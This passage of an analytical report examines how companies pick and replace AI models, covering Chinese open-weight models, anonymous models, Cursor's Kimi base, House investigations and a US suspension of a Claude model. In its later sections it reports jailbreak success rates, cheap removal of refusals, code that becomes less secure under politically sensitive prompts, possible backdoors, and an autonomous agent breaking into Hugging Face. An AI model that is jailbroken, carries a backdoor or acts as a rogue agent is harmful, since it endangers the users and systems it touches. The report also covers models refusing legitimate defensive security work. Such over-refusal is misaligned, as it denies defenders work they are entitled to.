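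The kind of model builders were downloading also changed, so we can't conclude that they came to prefer secrecy. Up to 2022, more than three quarters of downloads went to text encoders such as Google's BERT, which turn text into numbers for searching or sorting. These models are small, and their publishers usually disclosed the data. By 2025 the encoders' share had fallen to about a third, while the share of text decoders, the design behind most chatbots, had risen from 8.1% to 20.8%. Someone who wants a chatbot can't use BERT instead, however well its makers documented it. A fair test of whether disclosure matters would compare two equally capable models released at the same time, only one of which came with its data.

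The figures show that people download models in large numbers even when the data is undisclosed or the licence information is missing, although a third of surveyed users called licences critical. Many downloads probably come from hobbyists and students who will never sell a product.

Most downloads still go to models that run on modest machines, which fits with users calling size critical more often than any other item. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters (the numerical values that make up its weights) in 2025, compared with 326 million in 2023. The 2025 mean was much higher, at 20.8 billion, because of a few huge models.

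Builders also often get their copies from someone other than the developer. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models to run more easily, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received more than 22% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Each repackager is another party a builder would have to check. Judging by downloads, many people think the convenience outweighs that drawback.

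### How often projects replace a model

Keeping a model through several releases is better evidence that a project relies on it than downloading it is. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) examined 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that load models from Hugging Face. They compared the models named in each release's code with those named in the next. When an edit removed one model from a file and added another to the same file, a researcher checked whether the developer had meant to replace the first with the second.

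Of 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases, 14.4% showed any change of model. There were 1,426 individual changes:

- 1,263 additions (88.6%)
- 119 removals (8.3%)
- 44 replacements (3.1%)

Reusing a project's existing model in another part of its code also counted as an addition, so not all additions were new choices. Some projects maintain several versions in parallel, and the researchers followed each one separately. Of the 451 versions they followed, 23 (5.1%) ever replaced a model.

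Ordinary software libraries changed in 38.1% of the same release pairs. Much of that gap comes from routine updates to newer versions of the same library, which the researchers could not track for models because so few carry version numbers. Replacing one library with another was also uncommon, at 7.3% of the versions. Low turnover may therefore reflect a general reluctance to replace components that work more than anything specific to models.

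The developers explained only 328 of the changes (23%) in places such as commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their edits. Some explanations fell into more than one group.

| Stated reason | Share of explained changes |
|---|---|
| Adding new functions | 36.6% |
| Filling gaps in testing | 32.6% |
| Saving time, memory or computing power | 13.1% |
| Changes in models or software made by others | 11.9% |
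| Preparing or encoding data | 10.1% |

The testing category is unique to models. Developers often add a second model to check the first or the code around it. One project added several models just to test how its software split up text in nine African languages. Banyongrakkul and colleagues call this "testing by proxy" and attribute it to uncertainty about how models behave. These builders respond to that uncertainty by testing more, and they keep the model.

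Replacements had more practical causes, most often saving resources, which was the reason for 17 of the 29 replacements with a stated reason (58.6%). One project replaced the speech-recognition model whisper-small with the smaller whisper-tiny to save disk space. Another swapped a full model for a tiny one with random weights to speed up its automated tests. A model with random weights can't do useful work, so that swap isn't evidence of whether the developers trusted the original.

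Developers made only four of the explained changes because of poor or inconsistent output, and three because of new usage policies or restrictions on access. In one of those three, a developer switched to the model gte-base-en-v1.5 to avoid a licence agreement and a compulsory account. The researchers sorted the stated reasons into 20 categories, none of which concerns the origin of training data, a model's lineage or its developer's safety report.

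Some developers may still have changed models for these reasons. More than three quarters of all changes were unexplained, and a developer who dropped a model over a legal worry would have good reason not to say so publicly. The method also misses models named in separate settings files and replacements spread over several files or edits. All the projects are open-source, written in Python and regularly updated, so companies' private code may differ.

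The study's data don't include models that a team tried and rejected before releasing anything. The survey's users said they often switch when information is missing, and most of that switching may happen at this early stage, when changing models takes an afternoon. Few replacements after release could mean that developers are content with their models, or only that switching has become too much work.

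Many builders also load whatever model files the publisher currently offers. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of each model's files, and a developer can protect a product from later changes simply by naming the exact version to load. Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 12% of projects did this, and they found it just as rare in their own sample.

### Using a model without knowing who made it

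OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. It sometimes lists a model without naming its maker, usually because the maker wants feedback before an official launch. Developers who use such a model know even less about where it came from than customers of an ordinary closed model, who at least know which company made it.

The largest case so far is Ox Alpha, which appeared on 20 August 2026. It was free, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that also offered it, described usage as nearly unlimited. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), the model processed about 23.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) on OpenRouter in the seven days ending on 25 August. The runner-up, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, processed about 11.6 trillion. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, did not announce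 that Ox Alpha was its own model until after that period. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported the launch on 27 August.

Quasar Alpha, an earlier anonymous model, led OpenRouter's figures for programming use for several days in a row while developers were still guessing who had made it, according to Kilo's *Quasar Alpha*, a post on a software company's blog. Another, Hunter Alpha, processed more than 160 billion tokens within days of appearing in March 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. A notice on Hunter Alpha's page warned that the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model.

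Ox Alpha's users had trouble even finding out what would happen to their text. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) compared the terms. According to OpenRouter's page for the model, the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them, although the site's broader terms for anonymous models allowed training. OpenCode promised that its unnamed provider kept nothing. Zhipu had been on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, since January 2025, but users could not take that into account without knowing that Zhipu was involved.

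Many developers were curious about who had made Ox Alpha. One built a tool that sent the model nine technical probes and compared the results with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of the nine. Others suspected Xiaomi or Microsoft. On 23 August, when the maker was still unidentified, SiliconANGLE reported that usage had not slowed.

As Yicai Global points out, token counts don't measure users, requests or successful tasks, and a few coding agents running all night can use more tokens than a great many people asking questions. Price also affects the counts, because developers will try a free model that they would never pay for. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter to measure adoption, partly because its figures lean towards models that people can't get elsewhere. An anonymous preview is an extreme case of such a model.

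The figures therefore show that developers will try a model from an unknown maker on a very large scale, but they are poor evidence that companies would build products on one. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* notes that European data protection law requires a contract with a named company before that company processes personal data, which rules out an anonymous provider. It advised European businesses to test Ox Alpha only with material that didn't matter. The token counts can't show how many developers limited their tests in this way, or how many gave the model their employer's code.

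## Rejecting models because of their country of origin

Ox Alpha's users didn't know that a Chinese company had made the model until the company announced it. Customers of Cursor, an American AI coding tool, were similarly unaware of the origin of Composer 2, a model Cursor launched under its own brand. In March 2026, soon after the launch, an outsider discovered that it was a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, has since told Congress that it may phase out Chinese models. This is the best-documented case of an American builder turning away from models because of their origin, but Cursor was still selling a model based on Kimi at the end of November 2026, and it had other reasons to want a replacement.

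### Why Cursor chose Kimi

Cursor's researchers compared several base models before they began training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names three, all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers tested each model on coding knowledge, on reconstructing a file after a long series of edits, and on predicting the text of Cursor's private code.

| Base model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | Error in tracking edits (lower is better) | Error in predicting Cursor's code (lower is better) |
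|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

DeepSeek did best on two of the three tests, but the researchers picked Kimi, citing its generally strong performance and how efficiently it ran on their systems. They don't mention training data, lineage or country of origin among their reasons. They were also willing to test GLM-5, although its maker had been on the US Entity List for more than a year, so Chinese origin evidently didn't rule a model out at this stage.

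Cursor may not have had much choice. VentureBeat argued that Western laboratories offered few open-weight models suitable for this kind of work. Google's largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's largest open-weight model used about 5 billion parameters for each token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. VentureBeat added that OpenAI's open-weight models had a reputation for responding poorly to heavy further training, but cited no tests.

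### What Cursor disclosed, and when

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer and read the model's internal name, which contained "kimi-k2p5". The previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked such interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, while VentureBeat and the congressional investigators credit an outside developer.

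Cursor quickly confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, one of its vice-presidents, said that roughly a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the failure to name the base model a mistake, and the company promised to name it next time.

Cursor kept that promise. Its technical report, published after the discovery, names Kimi and explains how the researchers chose it. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor also named Kimi K2.5 in the announcement when it launched Composer 2.5 on 18 May. According to Cursor's product page, *Composer*, 85% of the compute for the new model went into Cursor's own additional training.

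VentureBeat suggested two motives for Cursor's initial silence: investors valued it at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company, and some government and corporate customers care whether their software has Chinese origins. Both are guesses, but if the second is right, Kimi's origin affected what Cursor told its customers before it affected which model Cursor used. Customers who objected to Chinese models could not have acted on this, because Cursor had withheld the fact that it was using one.

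Cursor's silence also raised a licensing question. Kimi K2.5's licence lets anyone use the model commercially, but it requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". In *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, cozypet argued that the rule was written for companies exactly like Cursor, whose interface showed only the name "Composer 2".

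In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership". A separate agreement like this can replace the terms of a public licence, though Moonshot did not say whether this one waived the display rule. Cursor may have broken the rule at launch, but Moonshot, which was entitled to enforce it, seems to have been satisfied.

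### The plan to phase out Chinese models

On 29 April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives wrote to Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, and to Airbnb about their use of Chinese models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee on China, told Jones (2026) that such models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Less than three weeks later, Cursor launched Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi base. The start of the inquiry did not make Cursor change course, at least for a model that must have been nearly finished.

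By November, Anysphere had told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out PRC-developed open-weight models because of geopolitical risk". Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, points out that the plan is exploratory, with no decision or timetable. "Geopolitical risk" could mean customers who refuse Chinese technology, a future American ban, Chinese limits on exporting new models, or bad publicity. The phrase does not suggest that Cursor's engineers had found anything wrong with Kimi.

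Cursor's change of ownership gave it a separate reason to leave. In April it announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the first result of the partnership in July, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). Cursor also says on its Composer page that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing.

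A company whose owner makes foundation models would probably move away from a rival's model anyway, and a company answering questions from Congress has good reason to describe such a move as a response to geopolitical risk. Political pressure may have hastened the plan or widened it to cover all Chinese models, but the evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the purchase. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Composer 2.5, still based on Kimi, remained available after the change.

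There is little sign that customers pressured Cursor over its model's Chinese base. The Composer page carries praise for Composer 2.5 from an engineering manager at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and an engineer at Ramp, a finance company. Cursor chose favourable quotations, and customers who left would not appear there. Still, staff at two companies that handle other people's money endorsed a model whose Chinese base Cursor openly described.

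### Why Airbnb and DoorDash have kept Chinese models

As early as October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said openly that the company preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, 2025). Around the same time, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said he had moved his company's work to an earlier Kimi model because it performed much better.

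Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, the food delivery company, had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

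In their letter to Chesky, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee asked for any security tests of the weights and any internal comparison with models from other countries. They also asked whether Airbnb had looked into where the training data came from, whether anyone had audited the weights for backdoors and, if not, whether staff had discussed the decision not to. These are sensible questions, though no audit could have ruled out every backdoor.

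DoorDash joined the inquiry in July. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had 25 Chinese model families in what it called "non-trivial" use, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. It could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

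The estimate helps explain why DoorDash might see no need to act early. If a company can replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, it loses little by waiting to see whether the government restricts them. But a sudden ban would leave DoorDash with months of work to replace the embedded model. Press accounts of the inquiry don't mention a plan like Anysphere's at either company.

### What the House committees found

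Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the two committees, published their report on 20 November 2026. House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release, describes an inquiry into the models' origin, data and training and into how companies acquire them. The chairmen drew five main conclusions:

- American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to trace.
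- Companies adopt them for their price, their adaptability and performance close to that of the best models.
- Much of China's progress depends on copying the abilities of American models.
- The Chinese government promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them.
- The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of the ways these models behave differently.

The first two conclusions have the best evidence. Figures for spending on AI will miss companies that download models for free. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year from the largest site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. That ranking fits what Cursor's shortlist and Chesky's remark suggest about why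 builders choose Chinese models.

In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay $5 billion to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, and nobody could do that with equipment on thousands of phone masts. But the chairmen are right that models are harder to find, since a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Cursor's customers learned where Composer 2 came from only because somebody read a label in the network traffic.

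The chairmen made twelve recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models, systematically evaluate Chinese ones, and set a standard for recording where models come from, along with an AI bill of materials. They also want it to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

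Under those bans, Airbnb could probably keep using Qwen to answer guests. Cursor would be in a harder position, because its customers may do government work. A defence contractor might have to find out whether its programmers use Composer and which model Composer is based on. A rule about federal contracts could therefore affect many companies that never deal with the government directly.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubts that companies will act on their own. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he says they would "as always" put lower costs ahead of security. Airbnb's stated reasons for choosing Qwen are consistent with that, though the company also took a security measure by keeping its data on American servers.

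### How Chinese models behave in tests

The committees' letter to Airbnb cites an evaluation that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in September 2025. When the centre's testers used common jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Cisco had reported in January 2025 that all of its attacks on R1 succeeded. But Cisco's attacks also worked 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so weak refusals are a real fault in R1 but are not specific to Chinese models.

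How much this matters depends on the product. A guest who tricks a holiday company's chatbot into explaining how to make malware embarrasses the company, but could probably have found the answer elsewhere. A builder can also put its own filters around a model. In their letter to Airbnb, the committees go further and claim that Qwen has "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba must obey the same Chinese content rules as DeepSeek. They infer this from the law, but could have tested it by giving Qwen the same malicious requests.

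The research on code is more worrying for a company like Cursor. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that it had asked R1 to write programs, varying details in the requests that had no bearing on the code. When the requests contained no politically sensitive words, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% for requests that described the program as part of an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so the effect came from the model and not from DeepSeek's online service. It thought the effect was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage.

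A builder who tested R1 only on ordinary requests would have missed this increase. But nearly a fifth of the programs were flawed even without a sensitive word, and a company that checks all generated code has a chance of catching both those flaws and the additional ones that appear with sensitive words. CrowdStrike tested R1, an older model, so its result gives Cursor a reason to run the same test on Kimi but does not show that Kimi has the same problem.

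Slanted answers can survive further training by another company. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the China Media Project found that a chatbot in a Ugandan language, fine-tuned from Qwen 3, repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Such slant would matter in a chatbot for schools or a news service, but hardly at all in one that answers questions about refunds.

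American models also carry some Chinese state influence. In a *Nature* study reported by Fortune (2026), several versions of Claude and GPT could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 state-scripted news items, its answers became more favourable to Beijing. Text from the Chinese state can therefore reach a model through the open web, wherever its developer is based, so refusing Chinese models reduces a builder's exposure to this influence without eliminating it.

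US officials have also raised concerns that have little to do with how a model behaves for the company using it. In their foreword, the chairmen write that the government's standards institute, NIST, judged Z.ai's newest model to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny gives their estimate that someone could cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400. They also describe break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to worry about the release of such models, but a bank can't protect itself from an attacker who uses DeepSeek by refusing to use DeepSeek itself.

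The joint advisory that three US security agencies issued in September 2026 is mostly about how Chinese developers made their models. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including Claude and GPT, since at least late 2024. The agencies described this distillation as "the core" of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

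If the accusation is correct, Moonshot trained Kimi partly on answers from closed American models without permission. A builder's lawyer, if cautious, might worry about future claims or sanctions against companies that use such a model. The advisory gives an engineer less reason to reject it, because training on answers copied from Claude or GPT does not make a Chinese backdoor more likely. Those answers may even partly explain why the Chinese models perform so well.

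### Bans on the app, the service and the weights

A government or company's ban on DeepSeek may cover DeepSeek's app and website, the hosted models DeepSeek sells access to, or the model weights, but people often don't specify which. Of these, only the weights can be used without sending text to DeepSeek's servers.

The early bans on DeepSeek mainly covered its app and online services. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The following month, the Australian government told its departments to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from official systems and devices. The Australian wording is broader, and a cautious department might well read "products" as including the model weights.

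Microsoft made the clearest distinction, rejecting DeepSeek as a service provider but accepting its model weights. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees could not use the DeepSeek app because their data might go to China and Chinese propaganda might shape the answers. At the time, Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its own cloud service, where the data stayed with Microsoft.

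The House chairmen's proposal would bar the models themselves from federal work and critical infrastructure, so moving the weights to an American server would not get around it. In an earlier letter, described by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen and other Republicans had asked the Department of War to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company. That listing would restrict the department's contracts with DeepSeek, but it would not by itself forbid anyone to download the weights.

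Officials have disagreed about going further. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List in 2025, and a source said this would effectively cut off American access unless companies had a licence. That is doubtful for open-weight models, where a listing may worry a company's lawyers more than it restricts its engineers. Z.ai was already on the list when Cursor tested GLM-5 and when large numbers of developers started using Ox Alpha.

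### What country of origin can tell a builder

The argument for treating origin as a warning sign is that if nobody can rule out a backdoor by examining the weights, it is reasonable to consider who had the opportunity and motive to plant one. The committees point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to support state intelligence work. An American developer could also plant a backdoor, but an American company could more easily sue that developer and would have less reason to fear that it was helping a hostile government.

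The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues more broadly that wide use of Chinese AI gives Beijing leverage and spreads security flaws even if the Chinese government does nothing. A builder might accept this and still see little reason to act alone, since one company giving up Qwen makes almost no difference to a country's dependence on China. The argument is therefore a good reason for government policy but a much weaker reason for a particular company to change its model.

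People who would judge a model by how a company uses it reply that most of the practical risks depend on where the model runs and what it can do there. The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, though it doesn't address every concern.

| Concern | Running the weights on American servers | Testing before use |
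|---|---|---|
| Customer data reaching China | Removes the most direct route | Can show whether the system contacts outside servers |
| Censored or slanted answers | No effect | Finds them on the subjects tested |
| Less secure code after certain words | No effect | Finds it if testers try those words |
| A deliberate backdoor | Can limit the damage if the system is isolated | Likely to miss it |
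| A future American ban | No protection | No protection |
| China withholding newer versions | Keeps the current version available | No protection |

On this evidence, origin deserves most weight when a hidden fault could do serious harm and would be hard to spot. Airbnb's summaries of support calls are a poor target for sabotage, and an employee can check a strange summary against the original call. Cursor's model writes software for other companies and runs commands on their computers, so a backdoor could affect thousands of businesses before anyone noticed. Cursor's extensive retraining may have changed the behaviour its model inherited from Kimi, but it may not have removed a hidden fault. Builders concerned about censorship can try to remove it by retraining a model, which is a more specific remedy than rejecting every model from one country.

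Anysphere did not cite this kind of risk as a reason for its plan. It chose Kimi for its test results and running costs, and the most likely reasons for it to leave are political exposure and a new owner. Airbnb chose Qwen for speed and price. Only Microsoft gave a reason related to the product it was refusing, and that reason concerned the app.

Political exposure can also increase without any new evidence about the models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Two months later, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, said that the Trump administration was considering making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. The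 aim was to discourage their use without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Such a rule would give companies that have kept quiet about using a Chinese model a new reason to replace it, even if its performance had not changed.

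## Leaving closed models that the supplier can change or withdraw

If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Airbnb could keep running the copies it already has. A company that builds on Claude or GPT has no copy to fall back on if the supplier updates the model, restricts what it will answer or who may use it, retires it, or ends the contract. Careful testing gives little protection, because the supplier can withdraw a model soon after it passes every test.

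Retirement is the most predictable of these events, although Facchini found that even then the promised notice can be zero. The others can come as a surprise. In the summer of 2026, a US government order took two of the most capable models away from all their customers, and OpenAI decided to stop supplying one of the best-known coding tools. Around the same time, some companies moved work from closed models to open weights. Their reported reasons concern money and control over their own products more than any belief that the closed models were unsafe.

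### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, said the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own staff. The law firm Steptoe traces this to the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving a foreigner access on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models running.

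The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic opposed the order and ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, the order removed very little danger, because an attacker could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

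Builders who had pinned a version, so that their programs requested one dated release by name, lost access like everyone else. Business Tech Navigator, a trade site, reports that requests for "claude-fable-5-20260609" began to return a "model not found" error. The State of AI, another trade site, reports that running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model. Neither is a strong source, and the two accounts may describe different Anthropic products. A builder can easily spot an error message, but may notice a switch to a weaker model only when the answers get worse.

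The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, as the research firm Gartner pointed out in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*. Few companies can have built a product around it in that time. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have done much more damage.

### How Anthropic's customers responded

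Many customers asked for the model back. Two days after the order, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. They argued that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also warned that China's Zhipu would fill the gap with its model GLM-5.2.

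Customers abroad had more reason to see the order as a warning. An article hosted by the Indian security company Quick Heal quotes a commentator who said that Indian teams had lost access overnight with "no warning and no recourse". He advised them to use more suppliers and seek protection in their contracts. The order also gave American customers something new to consider. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on the nationality of people who use AI. If the supplier had been better prepared, a bank with engineers in London and Mumbai might have kept its access, but only for some of its staff.

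Spending data shows little sign that customers have left Anthropic for good. The payments company Ramp analysed purchases by more than 70,000 American companies, and *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that Fable 5 gained less ground than expected. According to Zhao (赵) in *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report on the same data, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of these companies' spending on Anthropic's products two months after launch. Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, had already overtaken it. So customers were avoiding the expensive model but still paying Anthropic, even though it had switched Fable 5 off.

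Analysts and investors told the Financial Times that fears of another restriction had faded, and that political uncertainty now mattered less than price and performance. Some of them had a financial interest in saying so, because Anthropic was preparing to go public. But Anthropic's revenue supports their view. Although the order hurt growth in June, annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

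Ramp's chief economist also blamed Fable 5's slow uptake on a data-retention rule, but seems to have been wrong to attribute the rule to the Trump administration. On the day of the order, Anthropic described keeping customers' data for 30 days as its own policy, adopted to investigate jailbreaks, and conceded that the policy hurt it with customers. A bank that forbids its suppliers to keep data could refuse Fable 5 for that reason alone, even if it had no concerns about export controls.

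The order's political effect in Europe outlasted the ban. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers those fears overblown, because the administration was reacting hastily to an alleged jailbreak and had better ways to pressure its allies. But the European Union's top digital official had asked Washington to guarantee future access to American chips and models, and went home without that guarantee. Reiners thinks European companies may find Chinese open-weight models hard to resist, since they are cheap and offer an alternative to American suppliers. A European company can reasonably prepare for another cut-off even if it doesn't believe Washington planned the first one as a threat.

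### OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor

A supplier can also drop a single customer. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would wind down the contract that gave Cursor's users access to its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives 12 November as the proposed shutoff date. That was 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for.

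OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave the example of Twitter, which Musk bought and which is now part of SpaceX. In this case, the supplier's distrust of its customer caused the break. OpenAI and SpaceX are also direct competitors, since SpaceX owns the maker of Grok, and The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

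Cursor was unusually well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models. It had its own Composer models, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that it was already offering Grok 4.5. A small company whose only product ran on GPT would have had eleven weeks to choose a new model, rewrite its instructions and test everything again. Better engineering could not have prevented the problem, because Cursor lost its supplier after a change of owner.

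### Why Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face. Leading American models declined to help Hugging Face analyse the data from the attack. Soni and Singh (2026) explain in the Reuters report *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* that the models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

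These refusals were partly deliberate. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has protections that block such work. Attackers have tricked models by pretending to do defensive work, so suppliers can't simply believe every customer who claims to be the victim. The security consultant Lukasz Olejnik replied that restricting defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, proposed keeping the safeguards but giving customers different levels of access.

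OpenAI then did something similar by admitting Hugging Face to its "trusted access" programme. That probably solves the problem if Hugging Face is attacked again, but a less famous company might wait longer for access, and applying during an attack would be difficult. A builder's security team can check for this sort of restriction in advance by giving a closed model the records of an old attack and seeing whether it refuses the task.

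Hugging Face needed one job done quickly and chose a model that would do it, so its choice shouldn't be treated as a general rejection of American models. The company also hosts and promotes open models, which gave its co-founder Clément Delangue a commercial interest in concluding that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions. Still, Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 even though its maker was on the US Entity List at the time, which is good evidence that a supplier's restrictions can matter more than its country of origin.

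### Changes that keep the same name

Fable 5 returned in July under the same name, but it did not handle every request as before. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. A coding product built on Fable 5 could therefore give worse answers to some harmless questions than it had in June, even if its developers had not changed its code.

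Anthropic announced this change and said it would notify users when it blocked a request. Without the announcement or notifications, a builder would have seen only that certain tasks had started to go badly, and might have spent days looking for a bug in its own software. Soon after the relaunch, some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse in general. These complaints are hard to settle because users can't run the June version beside the July one.

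There is much better evidence that closed models change without notice than that such a change has broken a particular product. Facchini's repeated experiment measured a shift in GPT-4.1's investment decisions under the same dated name, but no investor was relying on those decisions. To prove publicly that an unannounced change broke its product, a company would need to have saved answers from before and after the change, ruled out its own updates, and told its customers about the failure. Most companies have no reason to tell them. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

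### Harvey and Thomson Reuters build on open weights

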